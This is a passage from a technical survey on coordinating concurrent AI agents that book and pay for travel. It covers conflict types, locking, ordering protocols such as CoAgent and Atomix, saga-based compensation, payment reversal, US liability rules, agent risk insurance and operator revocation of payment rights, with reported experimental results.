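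If the date agent never looked for tickets, only the first arrow would remain. The result would be serializable, because it would be the same as if the customer had changed the date just after the purchase, but the customer would still have a ticket for the wrong day. Serializability therefore prevents only the errors that the agents would have avoided by working one at a time. It also accepts either order, even if the customer would much prefer one of them.

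Serializability is stricter than some work requires. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts the four standard database guarantees to agents and lets the designer declare how much isolation a task needs. Agents with unrelated tasks get separate resources. Agents building something together work on their own copies and merge them regularly. Competing agents work in separate environments, and the system keeps the best result.

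Their system scored 74.6% on 104 data-science tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model. On one group of these tasks, its score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps could affect the agent's files and memory. That experiment tests whether an agent's failed attempts mislead its later ones, not whether agents working at the same time interfere with each other. The tasks involved no bookings or payments.

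### Five kinds of conflict

Khan describes five ways in which concurrent work can go wrong. The examples here apply them to the travel firm.

| Conflict | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent acts on a value that has since changed | The flight agent books the old date |
| Phantom tool | A tool disappears between planning and use | The agent plans to hold a seat, but the firm has withdrawn the hold function |
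| Causal cascade | Work survives although the work it relied on was cancelled | A room near the airport stays booked after the firm drops the late flight |
| Tool-effect reordering | Effects happen in a different order from the one the agent asked for | The confirmation email goes out before the airline refuses the ticket |
| Split view | Two copies of a record differ | One agent sees 14 June and another sees 21 June |

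Khan calls a generation stale when an agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then commits. This definition depends only on timing, so it covers the 14 June ticket whether or not the date agent looked for tickets. It therefore catches some errors that serializability allows.

The paper uses proof-checking software to prove that programs for detecting the first four conflicts match their formal definitions, although the detector for causal cascades can raise false alarms when it works from ordinary logs. It also proves that three working runtimes prevent stale generations, though one does so only if every operation writes something. For the other conflicts, the proofs cover models and small prototypes. The software checked 274 proof obligations in total. The proofs rely on two assumptions about how the programs represent data and a third that the computer's basic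 locks work correctly.

These proofs cover only the shared store, so a firm relying on them would have to make sure its agents don't send any purchase until the runtime has accepted their work.

Khan found that effects can happen out of order in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model requests several tool calls in one turn, the framework's standard component starts them all at once. In the test, a model had to set up a database in five steps, starting with creating it and ending with opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps together in all 30 runs, and the effects happened out of order in 22. The software could send live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by requesting one step at a time.

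The framework returned results in the order the model had requested them, so the error was not visible in the conversation log. Running the calls strictly in order removed the error from all 33 turns in which any model had requested several steps. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so 22 in 30 is not a rate for real systems. However, the test used the released framework and calls that models wrote.

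Outdated reads depend on agents sharing records that change. Khan's detector found none in 600 recorded runs of existing multi-agent systems, few of which had agents reading and rewriting the same records. It found outdated reads between agents in 89 of 100 runs of a workspace modelled on public example code, where three agents shared a task list and notes. The travel firm's shared trip record is more like this workspace than like the existing systems.

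### Locking and checking at the end

Databases have two classic ways to make concurrent work serializable. One is two-phase locking, in which an agent must lock a record before using it. Several agents can share a lock to read a record, but an agent needs an exclusive lock to write to it. Each agent keeps its locks until its work commits. If the flight agent had locked the trip date, the customer's change would have had to wait until the agent bought the ticket.

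With optimistic concurrency control, agents work without waiting for each other. The system records what each agent reads and keeps the agent's changes in a private buffer. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anything it read has changed. If not, the system publishes the agent's changes. Otherwise it discards them, and the agent starts again. In the example, the system would detect the new date and have the flight agent redo its work.

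Both methods work well only when tasks are short. A database transaction may hold a lock for milliseconds, but an agent that holds one while it thinks for five minutes would stop the customer from changing the date for all that time. Agents also tend to read much more than they need, so they lock many records. If two agents have both read the trip record and both want to change it, each waits for the other to release its lock, and neither can continue. Optimistic control avoids this deadlock but may throw away several minutes of model work because of one small change.

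Both methods have a more basic problem with actions that take effect at other companies. Optimistic control needs to hold changes in a private buffer, but the firm can't get an airline ticket's confirmation number without buying the ticket. Locking needs a way to undo changes, because a database breaks a deadlock by rolling back one of the transactions. If that transaction has bought a non-refundable ticket, the database can release the transaction's locks but can't recover the money.

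Part of the difficulty comes from treating an agent's whole task as one transaction. An arbiter could let the flight agent search without locks, then check and lock the date just before sending the purchase and unlock it when the airline replies. That would have prevented the wrong ticket in Khan's example. If the airline didn't reply, the arbiter would have to keep the date locked or let it change while a purchase might still be going through. The arbiter would also need to know which facts the purchase depends on. *CoAgent* notes that S-Bus, which uses agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they have read, could not detect 74% of the reads in one coding workload.

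Khan measured how well locking and a form of optimistic control called snapshot isolation prevent outdated reads. Khan ran 100 sessions with GPT-4o for each combination below. The figures are the share of sessions with an outdated read.

| Task | No protection | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer change the same document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner hands a plan to an executor | 0% | 0% | 0% |
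| Three agents deal with a support ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The remaining 3% came from an agent that read an old ticket and passed on its decision without writing anything, so the final check never ran. In the document task, the editor and reviewer always conflicted because Khan designed it that way. Both methods prevented the conflict by dropping the reviewer's change in every session. The same rule would keep the travel firm from booking a wrong ticket, but the firm would still have to book the right one.

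The added cost was smaller than Khan had expected. Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) on one task, and otherwise showed no clear difference. Locking made the support task 62% more expensive with GPT-4o and 124% more expensive with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate test with heavier conflict, each discarded attempt cost about as much as one extra answer from the model. These exchanges were short, often only a few seconds long, so they are weak evidence of the cost for an agent that has to repeat an hour of work.

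The problem of ordering immediate effects is older than language-model agents. SafeHome, a 2021 system by Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, ordered the commands that smart-home routines send to physical devices. If one routine turns on every light while another turns them all off, the house should end up fully lit or fully dark, as if the routines had run one after the other. SafeHome offers several levels of isolation because stricter ordering can make people wait for their lights. The travel firm has the same choice between a quick response and a predictable result, but returning a ticket is much harder than switching a light back.

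### An order fixed in advance

*CoAgent* lets agents act at once and repairs conflicts as they appear. It relies on something that ordinary transactions lack, since a language model can judge whether a change affects its plan and redo only the affected part. It works like this:

1. Each agent gets a rank at launch. Suppose the date agent is 1, the flight agent is 2 and the hotel agent is 3.
2. Each tool declares what it reads and changes. If possible, it also registers an inverse action, and it saves whatever that action will need before making a change.
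3. When an agent reads a record, it sees changes by lower-ranked agents but not by higher-ranked ones.
4. Changes take effect immediately.
5. If an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the system sends the higher-ranked agent a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether its plan still holds and repairs it if necessary.
6. If a lower-ranked agent makes a change too late, the system uses the inverse actions to undo the higher-ranked changes that came first, then applies the changes in the right order. It can skip this when a higher-ranked agent has already overwritten the value completely.
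7. Work becomes final only after the agents have dealt with all outstanding notices.

Suppose the flight agent has read "14 June" and placed a free hold on a seat. When the date agent changes the trip to 21 June, the flight agent gets a notice, releases the seat and requests one for the new date. It can keep the passenger details and its choice of airline.

Notices go only from lower ranks to higher ones. If they went both ways, the agents might never finish. Suppose the flight is on Friday and the hotel booking starts on Saturday. The flight agent moves the flight to Saturday to match the hotel, while the hotel agent moves the booking to Friday to match the flight. Each then learns of the other's change, and both switch back. With fixed ranks, only the hotel agent adapts.

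A fixed order may not be the one the customer wants. If the customer asks for a new date after the flight agent has started, the date agent starts later and would presumably get a higher rank. The flight agent then gets no notice of the change and can correctly buy a ticket for 14 June, because it comes before the date agent in the order. The date agent can see the ticket and warn the customer, but stopping the purchase would have been better.

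*CoAgent* includes a proof sketch that the final result is serializable in rank order. The sketch assumes that each agent would succeed on its own, uses only registered tools and responds correctly to notices. It also assumes that each tool call takes effect at a single moment known to the system. An airline request that times out and goes through 90 seconds later breaks this assumption, so the arbiter still has to track pending requests separately.

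### How well the method worked

The researchers tested *CoAgent* on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials per pair. They took five tasks from a simulated office and five from a benchmark in which agents repair faults on a live Kubernetes cluster, then wrote a second task to conflict with each. All the agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash. A result counted as correct if it matched what the two agents would have produced by running one after the other, in either order.

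*CoAgent* came within 5% of the accuracy of running the agents one at a time, far above the 13% that uncoordinated agents achieved. The table compares speeds across all ten pairs and gives the times for the case where one agent copied a faulty service while another was repairing it.

| Method | Average speed | Time in the faulty-copy case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1× | 50.2 s |
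| No coordination | about 1.5× | 31.8 s, with a wrong result |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | 53.1 s |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 63.7 s |
| *CoAgent* | 1.4× | 32.8 s |

Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, which eliminated nearly all the speed it gained from parallel work. Optimistic control discarded an agent's work 0.95 times per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn, compared with 1.15 times for *CoAgent*. In the faulty-copy case, *CoAgent* notified the second agent, which corrected one setting. The whole repair took 6.4 seconds. Under optimistic control, the same agent spent about 29 seconds redoing its work.

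These pairs were designed to conflict, which favours methods that handle conflicts efficiently. With fewer conflicts, optimistic control would discard less work and the gap should shrink. The tests also involved only two agents at a time, and each percentage comes from 100 trials with one small model.

In five of those 100 trials, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. Khan's experiments suggest that this judgment is often necessary. When a model had to prioritize support tickets, replacing an outdated value with the current one changed its decision in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded sessions, the current value changed a reviewer's decision in all 43 cases and an engineer's in 18 of 33. It did not change the decision of an editor writing a definition from scratch in any of 100 cases. Restarting the editor after every change would therefore waste a lot of work, but ignoring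 changes would have misled the reviewer in all 43 cases.

Running the agents one at a time was still the most accurate and cheapest method. A firm might reasonably accept the extra 20 seconds or so for a trip that takes a minute to arrange, but running agents in parallel matters more when each one needs an hour.

### When an action has no inverse

*CoAgent* marks tools for payments and emails as unrecoverable and refuses each call until every lower-ranked agent has committed. It then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. No lower-ranked agent can change anything after that, so the action cannot end up out of order.

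In the example, the flight agent can search and compare fares while the date agent is working, but it can't buy a non-refundable ticket until the date is final. The hotel agent has to wait for both agents before it can pay for a non-refundable room. The agents therefore work in parallel but make their irreversible purchases in turn. Waiting does little harm if the date agent needs ten seconds. If the date agent waits two days for the customer to decide, the fare may rise or the seats may sell out, and if it never finishes, neither purchase happens. The paper reports no separate results for irreversible actions, so the average speed it gives doesn't show how much this waiting slows the agents.

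If a room has free cancellation, a developer could register cancellation as the inverse of booking it. But if *CoAgent* cancelled the booking and rebooked the room to correct the order of two changes, another guest could take the room in between. When rooms are scarce, it would be safer to treat even a refundable booking as unrecoverable.

### Waiting until earlier work is finished

*Atomix*, the runtime by Mohammadi and colleagues, also fixes an order in advance but uses it to decide when work can commit. It gives each group of actions a number *e*, called an epoch. For every resource, such as a file or a customer account, it also keeps a progress number, called a frontier, that starts at zero. The software that coordinates the agents raises this number only when all work up to that point has finished. A group can commit when

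frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it touches.

Suppose the flight booking is number 1 and involves the airline and the trip budget. The hotel booking is number 2 and involves the hotel and the same budget. Both bookings are refundable, so the agents can make them before the groups commit.

| Event | Airline | Hotel | Budget | What can commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
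| The hotel agent finishes first | 0 | 2 | 0 | Nothing, because the budget is still at 0 |
| The flight agent finishes | 1 | 2 | 2 | Both bookings |

The hotel booking has to wait because an earlier action on the budget is still unfinished. If the two agents were handling different customers' trips with separate budgets, neither would wait for the other. The rule doesn't add up prices, so the firm still needs its ledger to keep the total under $1,000.

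It also depends on the developer listing the right resources. If the confirmation email is in its own group that touches only the outgoing mailbox, it can be sent before the ticket is final. To prevent this, the developer must also list the trip record for the email's group, or the firm must put the email in the same group as the ticket.

### What the ordering rule adds

Mohammadi and colleagues tested *Atomix* on 30 tasks from each of three benchmarks: WebArena (websites), OSWorld (desktop programs) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop). They made 30% of tool calls fail, although they put real failure rates at 1% to 10%. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

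| Method | WebArena | OSWorld | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, with retries and the ordering rule | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Restoring a saved snapshot and retrying | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| Compensation only, with no retries or ordering rule | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| No protection | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The large gap comes from retrying. With a 30% failure rate at each step, a ten-step task has a 2.8% chance of avoiding every fault, so a method without retries almost always fails. Snapshots and retries did about as well as the full system on two benchmarks. On τ-bench, the full system was 12.5 percentage points ahead, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. In a simulated test, the full system succeeded 90% of the time, and removing only the ordering rule gave a success rate of 93%.

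The rule made a clearer difference in small tests designed to create conflicts. Two, four or eight agents each updated a shared counter 50 times. The final count was always right with the rule and always wrong without it. The researchers did not compare the rule with an ordinary lock on the counter, so the test shows only that the agents needed some way to take turns.

In another test, several agents tried alternative plans in parallel, and only one plan was supposed to count. Changes from the other plans never became visible in the shared store with the rule, but did in every run without it, although the system later cleaned them up. When agents worked on simulated websites in this way, the rule halved conflicts from 296 to 148 but left the success rate at about 77%.

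In 600 runs with two emails each, *Atomix* also released no emails before the agent's work was final. The unprotected system sent all 1,200 immediately, and the snapshot method sent 1,351, because restoring the snapshot did not recall emails and some retries sent them again. But the version without the ordering rule also released none early, so for a single agent's emails, holding them back until the work is final seems to be enough.

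The researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 4.0 Sonnet, which are now well behind the leading models. Newer models might recover from more faults without help, which would narrow the gap between the protected and unprotected systems. The prototype also runs as a single process and keeps its record of completed actions in memory, so a crash can cause duplicate actions.

If an agent hangs, the progress number for its resources stops rising, and every later group that needs those resources must wait. Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to the coordinating software to set a timeout and continue. The travel firm could then mark a ticket request as finished while it is still pending, so the firm needs evidence of the outcome before it raises the number.

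## What can be done after an effect that should not have happened?

Holds let a firm back out before it buys anything, but agents also complete purchases that turn out to be mistakes. A flight agent may buy a ticket for the old date, or a trip may fall through after the firm has booked half of it. The firm can then cancel what the providers allow, try to get its money back, and work out who pays for the rest.

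### Sagas

A version of this problem arose in databases, where long jobs kept other users waiting for the records they needed. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, with other work free to run in between. If any transaction in the saga fails, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for those already completed.

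Each step *T* therefore needs a matching compensation *C*. In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a design for language-model agents, when step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, then *C*ⱼ₋₂, and so on back to *C*₁. It does not compensate for the failed step, which is correct only if that step had no effect.

Suppose the travel firm books a $540 flight, a $350 room and a $70 airport transfer. The airline charges $60 to cancel and the hotel charges $35. The transfer company turns out to have no car.

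| Step | Result | Firm's net cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | The airline takes $540 | $540 |
| Book the room | The hotel takes $350 | $890 |
| Book the transfer | The company refuses | $890 |
| Cancel the room | The hotel returns $315 | $575 |
| Cancel the flight | The airline returns $480 | $95 |

The firm has paid $95 and the customer has no trip. A $110 taxi would have been better, since it would have kept both bookings and brought the total to exactly $1,000. The firm could also have requested the transfer first, when a refusal would have cost nothing. A non-refundable ticket is best bought last. If the $540 ticket had been non-refundable, the missing car would have cost the firm $575.

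Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. An agent that bought a ticket and then a seat upgrade may have to cancel the upgrade first to recover both payments. For independent bookings, deadlines can matter more. If the airline's cancellation fee rises in ten minutes, the arbiter should cancel the flight before the other bookings.

The arbiter should also count the $795 in refunds as spent until the money arrives, as it does with payments whose outcome is in doubt.

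### Why compensation is not reversal

Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, distinguish a rollback, which leaves no evidence of the original action or its reversal, from a compensation, which adds a correction. If a bank sends a transfer back, the account shows both transfers, and the bank may have charged a fee. Undoing an action is also difficult if someone has used its result in the meantime. In one of their examples, a transfer of 100 euros into an account makes it possible to send 90 euros to another. If the first transfer fails, the second may fail too.

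When a transaction fails, an ordinary database can also abort everything that relied on it. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, want compensation to leave that dependent work in place. Their example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. By then the sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to cancel the order, whether to keep the address, and whether to give a full refund or store credit. These decisions depend on the shop's policy, so no general rule for undoing a sale can cover them.

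The paper evaluates a compensation by comparing what happened with a hypothetical history in which the dependent work ran but the original transaction never did. The two histories need not end in the same state. For the travel firm, this comparison would show what a cancellation left behind, such as a fee or a guest the hotel turned away.

Korth and colleagues also require a compensation to finish once it has begun, since aborting it makes no sense. A database can enforce this on its own records, but a travel firm can't make a hotel accept a cancellation. If the hotel's booking service is down until after the cancellation deadline, the firm may lose the whole $350. The arbiter can only keep retrying the cancellation and tell an employee early enough to phone the hotel.

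A compensation can also happen twice. If the firm sends its customer a $315 refund, gets no reply and sends it again without an idempotency key, the customer may receive $630.

### When one agent cancels what another relies on

The hardest case for a firm with several agents can arise even when no cancellation fails or is repeated. Suppose one agent arranges a trip for Ana and another arranges for Ben to join her.

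| Time | Ana's agent | Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Books Ana's flight and a room with two beds | |
| 10:05 | Enters the room in the shared trip record | |
| 10:07 | | Reads that the room has a spare bed |
| 10:08 | | Buys Ben a non-refundable $180 train ticket |
| 10:12 | Learns that Ana's airport transfer has failed | |
| 10:13 | Cancels the room | |
| 10:14 | Cancels the flight and reports that it has undone everything | |
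| 10:20 | | Finds no booking, and the hotel is now full |

Ana's agent has compensated for every step in its own log. That log has no entry about Ben, because reading a shared record doesn't add one. Reversing the order of the cancellations would not have helped, because the purchase that relied on the room belonged to a different saga.

An arbiter could prevent this if Ben's agent had to register that it was relying on the room before buying the ticket. At 10:13, the arbiter would have refused the cancellation and moved the room to Ben's trip, while still letting Ana's agent cancel the flight. The drawback is that Ana's agent could no longer cancel its own booking without asking. Agents would also register many facts that turn out not to matter, so the firm might limit the rule to bookings that a non-refundable purchase depends on.

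### SagaLLM

Chang and Geng apply sagas to teams of agents. Their system stores three things outside the models: the bookings, a log of what each agent did and why, and a graph of which operations depend on which. When a step fails, the system uses the graph to decide what to compensate and in what order. It then asks a model to replan only the affected part. Separate checking agents, each with a short context, look for broken constraints.

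The paper illustrates the design with a $5,000 trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The compensation for each of the five bookings is a cancellation, and if the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotels and trains that depend on it. The experiments, run in March 2025, used four scheduling puzzles from REALM-Bench, a set of planning problems, instead of this trip. In the puzzles, a family prepares a Thanksgiving dinner or friends travel to a wedding, and in two of them a late flight or a traffic jam disrupts the plan.

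Without SagaLLM, the models often lost track of what had already happened. After the traffic alert, DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1:00 PM, although he had arrived there at 12:40. An agent with the same fault could cancel a booking it never made or forget one it did, which is a good reason to keep the log outside the model. The test is weak evidence for the compensation itself, because rescheduling a dinner involves no provider, fee or deadline. The paper claims that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet it also describes a plan by OpenAI's o1 as feasible. It reports no success rates over repeated runs, and the models tested are now all well behind the leading ones.

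### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave less of the recovery to the model. They presented RAC in May 2026 as an addition to existing agent frameworks. It intercepts every tool call and records it in a lasting log. When a call fails, RAC works through these steps:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. It asks a model for an alternative tool and tries that.
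3. If both fail, it rebuilds the order of events from the log and compensates for everything, starting with the latest action.
4. It adds a report of what it did to the agent's context, so the agent can decide what to do next.

To cancel an action, RAC needs to identify the tool that reverses it, much as *CoAgent* relies on registered inverse actions. A developer can specify the pairs of tools in the program, or the tool's provider can declare them in a new field that the researchers propose for the Model Context Protocol. Otherwise, RAC uses a model to find the right tool. The cancellation also needs the right input, such as the confirmation number from the original booking, which a model can also look for.

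The researchers compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent whose prompt included recovery instructions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran each planning task three times. On the standard tasks, nearly every method succeeded, though SagaLLM took much longer. They then added three tasks with failures that the prompt did not cover. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Added task | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
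|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail for a while | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, but the failure is permanent | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book flights for three people, where the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is closest to the travel firm's problem, since the agent has to cancel the first two bookings when the third fails. RAC also did worst on this task. Each run needed two cancellations, but RAC averaged 15 compensations. If each had cancelled a real ticket with a $60 fee, a run would have cost $900 instead of $120. When the researchers repeated the task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed in all three runs, and they suspect hallucinations were the cause. There were too few runs to show that RAC is reliable, but the results suggest that a separate log and recovery procedure probably help in some cases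 where instructions alone do not.

The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because its published code did not run, so Perera and colleagues had to repair it. In an extra test without limits on tokens or planning rounds, their repaired version got stuck on the permanent failure and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. A firm would need to cap how often an agent may book and cancel, whichever system it used.

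Three of RAC's rules would be risky for purchases. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is meant to prevent errors from harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, but the rule would also apply to a non-refundable ticket. If a compensation fails, the published procedure stops and reports the error, so if a hotel refused a cancellation, the flight could stay booked as well. The procedure also starts from the actions logged as completed, and a booking that timed out and went through later could be missing from the list.

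Ding and colleagues report that the works they surveyed focus more on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how they govern it or recover from errors in it. They call their collection a scoped map of the field and don't claim it is complete.

### Voids, refunds and chargebacks

Cancelling a booking and recovering the money are separate steps. A hotel may confirm a cancellation but keep the payment, or return the money without releasing the room. Payment remedies become available in a fairly fixed order.

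| Remedy | When it is available | Who starts it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | After the bank authorizes a card payment, before the merchant collects it | The merchant | It is too late once the payment has gone through |
| Refund | After the merchant has collected the money | The merchant | The merchant's terms may allow only part of the price, or nothing |
| Chargeback | After the charge reaches the cardholder's account | The cardholder, through the bank that issued the card | The cardholder needs an accepted reason, and the merchant can contest it |

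An agent can ask for a void or a refund, but the merchant has to carry it out. A void ends the card hold, while a refund is a new payment from the merchant back to the cardholder and may take several days to arrive.

A chargeback lets the cardholder dispute a payment without the merchant's agreement. The card network's rules set the accepted reasons and the deadline, often around 120 days. Typical reasons are fraud, a duplicate charge or a service that the merchant didn't provide. None of these clearly covers a ticket that a flight-booking agent bought for the wrong date. The airline would have a good defence, because it sold exactly what the agent requested and is ready to fly the passenger. The firm should also not request a refund and a chargeback at the same time, since it could be paid twice and have to return one payment.

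Instant bank transfers are much harder to reverse. A completed payment over FedNow or RTP, the main instant-payment networks in the United States, is final. The sender's bank can request the money back, but the recipient can refuse. With a transfer on a public blockchain, there is usually no bank to ask, and only whoever controls the receiving account can send the money back. An arbiter should therefore treat these payments as irreversible, even when the booking they pay for has free cancellation.

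### Who bears the loss in the United States

Whether a payment is final is a separate question from who bears the loss. A bank may be unable to recall a fraudulent transfer and still owe its customer the money. US law allocates these losses mainly by whether the payer authorized the payment, but also by the kind of payment.

The main rules for transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments, are in Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A consumer whose debit card is stolen can lose at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and normally at most $500 if they tell it later. They can lose more if they don't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of receiving a statement. But the rules don't protect a consumer against transfers by someone they gave access to the account, until they tell the bank to stop accepting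 that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this exception even when a family member or co-worker spends more than the consumer allowed.

The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The limit can also apply to business cards, although a company with ten or more employee cards may agree to accept more liability. Consumers can also dispute a credit card charge for something the merchant didn't deliver as agreed.

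Bank transfers sent by businesses fall mostly under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. If the bank and the business agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the business generally has to pay even for an order it never authorized. It can shift the loss to the bank if it proves that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor through access obtained from a source it controlled. Article 4A's rules for duplicate and excessive payments help the sender only under narrow conditions. One is that the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors, and the sender followed it but the bank did not.

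None of these rules was written with language-model agents in mind, and how they apply is unsettled. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. If a consumer gives an agent their bank login and it buys the wrong ticket, the bank could argue that the consumer must bear the loss, either because they made the payment using a tool or because they gave access to the company behind the agent. The consumer could reply that nobody authorized that purchase, though the commentary on family members makes this hard to argue. The case is harder if an attacker tricked the agent with instructions hidden on a web page, because the payment then resembles both an authorized mistake and a theft.

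Contract law leaves a similar gap. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Act doesn't specify when an agent's mistake is attributable to its user. That will often depend on proof of what the user authorized, which the firm would have to collect before the purchase.

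A payment company can fill part of this gap by contract. American Express, for example, has made a commitment about errors by registered agents. Such a promise matters most when an agent had permission to pay but bought the wrong thing, because the law helps least in that case. Its value depends on what counts as an error. If the flight and hotel agents each follow their instructions but together overspend the budget, it isn't obvious that either has made an error.

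### Paying for mistakes in advance

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng et al., 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for deciding in advance who pays when an agent's work goes wrong. The standard treats the agent's fee separately from the money the agent handles. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator accepts the result. This is enough for a task such as writing a report, where the user can lose little more than the fee.

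When an agent has to spend the user's money before anyone can check the result, the standard adds an underwriter. The underwriter estimates the risk, charges the user a premium and may require collateral from the company that provides the agent. If a covered failure occurs, the user can claim the loss up to an agreed limit. If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, a human can still approve the job, but the user then bears the whole risk.

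The paper's simulation uses a simple pricing rule:

premium = *p* × (1 − *s*) × *M* × (1 + *λ*)

Here *M* is the money at risk, *p* is the estimated chance of failure, *s* is the share covered by collateral, and *λ* is the underwriter's markup. Suppose a customer lets the travel firm's agent spend $620 on a ticket, and the underwriter puts the chance of failure at 5%. Under one of the collateral schedules in the simulation, the firm would post about $113 as collateral. With a 20% markup, the premium would be about $30. If the agent bought a useless ticket, the customer would get back $620, with $507 from the underwriter and the rest from the firm's collateral.

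Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew the true risk and charged no markup, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%. With a 100% markup, they bought cover for 13% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. Some of the benefit came from jobs that never took place because the provider refused to post collateral.

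The underwriter lost money without a markup, which the paper presents as evidence that it needs one. But a premium without a markup should break even on average under this formula, so the loss may have been bad luck in that run. When the underwriter failed to recognize any of the risky jobs, its premiums were so low that users bought cover for 82% of jobs, and its losses were nearly 50 times as large.

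The researchers did not base these failure rates on real agents, and they say the main obstacle is estimating the risk. They also assume that everyone learns the true outcome after each job. If the airline never answers, the evaluator may have no receipt to judge, and the customer could wait for compensation while the ticket request is still pending. If the customer is paid at that point, the ticket might still arrive an hour later, so the agreement would have to say who then owns it.

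## How can an operator stop the agents and account for every effect?

After the business in *TrustBound* pauses its hotel agent over an unanswered $200 payment request, someone still has to close the trip's books. Nandi and colleagues point out that this person needs to know which payments have already happened and whether any more can happen under permission the firm gave earlier. Pausing the agent doesn't establish either of these facts.

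An operator could mean any of four things by saying that a trip's payments are under control.

| Statement | Could another payment still happen? | Does the firm know what was paid? |
|---|---|---|
| The arbiter admits no new payments | Yes, from requests already sent | Not necessarily |
| Reserved money covers every possible payment | Yes, within the reserved amount | Not necessarily |
| No existing permission can produce another payment | No | Not necessarily |
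| The books are exactly closed | No | Yes |

### Why switching an agent off is not enough

An operator can cancel an agent's task, revoke its access token and end its program. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), also by Zhu and Wang, describes a case in which a purchase can still happen after all three succeed. Before the shutdown, the agent had reserved something at a provider and put a message in an outside queue. A remote program can still pick up that message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting down the remote program too would be a mistake if it were doing valid work for another customer.

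Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, produced this failure in real software. In a test of Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, Santos-Grueiro paused a write request after a server had authorized it, revoked the permission, and waited until every server had applied the change. When the request resumed, it went through in all 10 trials. In all 30 trials of NATS, another messaging system, the queue reported no stored or pending messages while work it had already handed out went on to publish more. The tests delayed requests on purpose, so they show that revocation can leave earlier work running, but not how often this happens.

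Santos-Grueiro then added a gate to Kafka that blocked new use of the revoked permission and reported success only after earlier requests had finished. None of the 10 earlier requests got through after that report, and unrelated requests could continue. The gate worked because it could track requests inside Kafka. A travel firm can't do that inside an airline's system, so it needs the airline to report when requests have finished.

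### Record, fence and discharge

Nandi and colleagues group payments into an epoch, a set whose scope the firm fixes in advance. One trip could be an epoch, so the firm could close its books while other trips continued. The arbiter, which they call a trusted payment service, follows three rules:

1. It records each payment in a lasting journal before giving it permission to go ahead.
2. To close the epoch, it raises a fence, after which it neither records new payments nor gives permission for any.
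3. It discharges every outstanding right, meaning that it establishes that the right can no longer produce a payment, and obtains a truthful outcome for every payment in the journal.

Recording comes first, just as an arbiter saves a budget reservation before sending a payment, so that a crash between the two steps can't leave a payment with no entry. Raising the fence can also leave a payment out of the copied journal. This happens if one part of the arbiter checks that the fence is down, another part raises it and copies the journal, and the first part then records a payment. The arbiter therefore has to record payments, grant permission and raise the fence one step at a time.

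A right is discharged when its payment has completed or the provider has permanently removed the permission. A timeout does not discharge it, and neither does a cancellation request without a reliable answer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that services differ in whether they can cancel a request, recognise a repeat or report an outcome, and suggests basing each service's recovery rules on which of these it can do.

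### The model and its proof

The paper's model has five variables. *J* is the journal, and *I* lists the payments that have ever received permission. *R* lists the rights that can still produce a payment, including requests waiting at the provider. *E* is the true list of payments that have happened, which the firm can't see directly. *F* records whether the fence is up. The lists start empty and the fence starts down. Five kinds of step can change these variables.

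| Step for payment *i* | When it can happen | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The fence is down and *i* is not in *J* | *i* joins *J* |
| Grant | The fence is down, and *i* is in *J* but not in *I* | *i* joins *I* and *R* |
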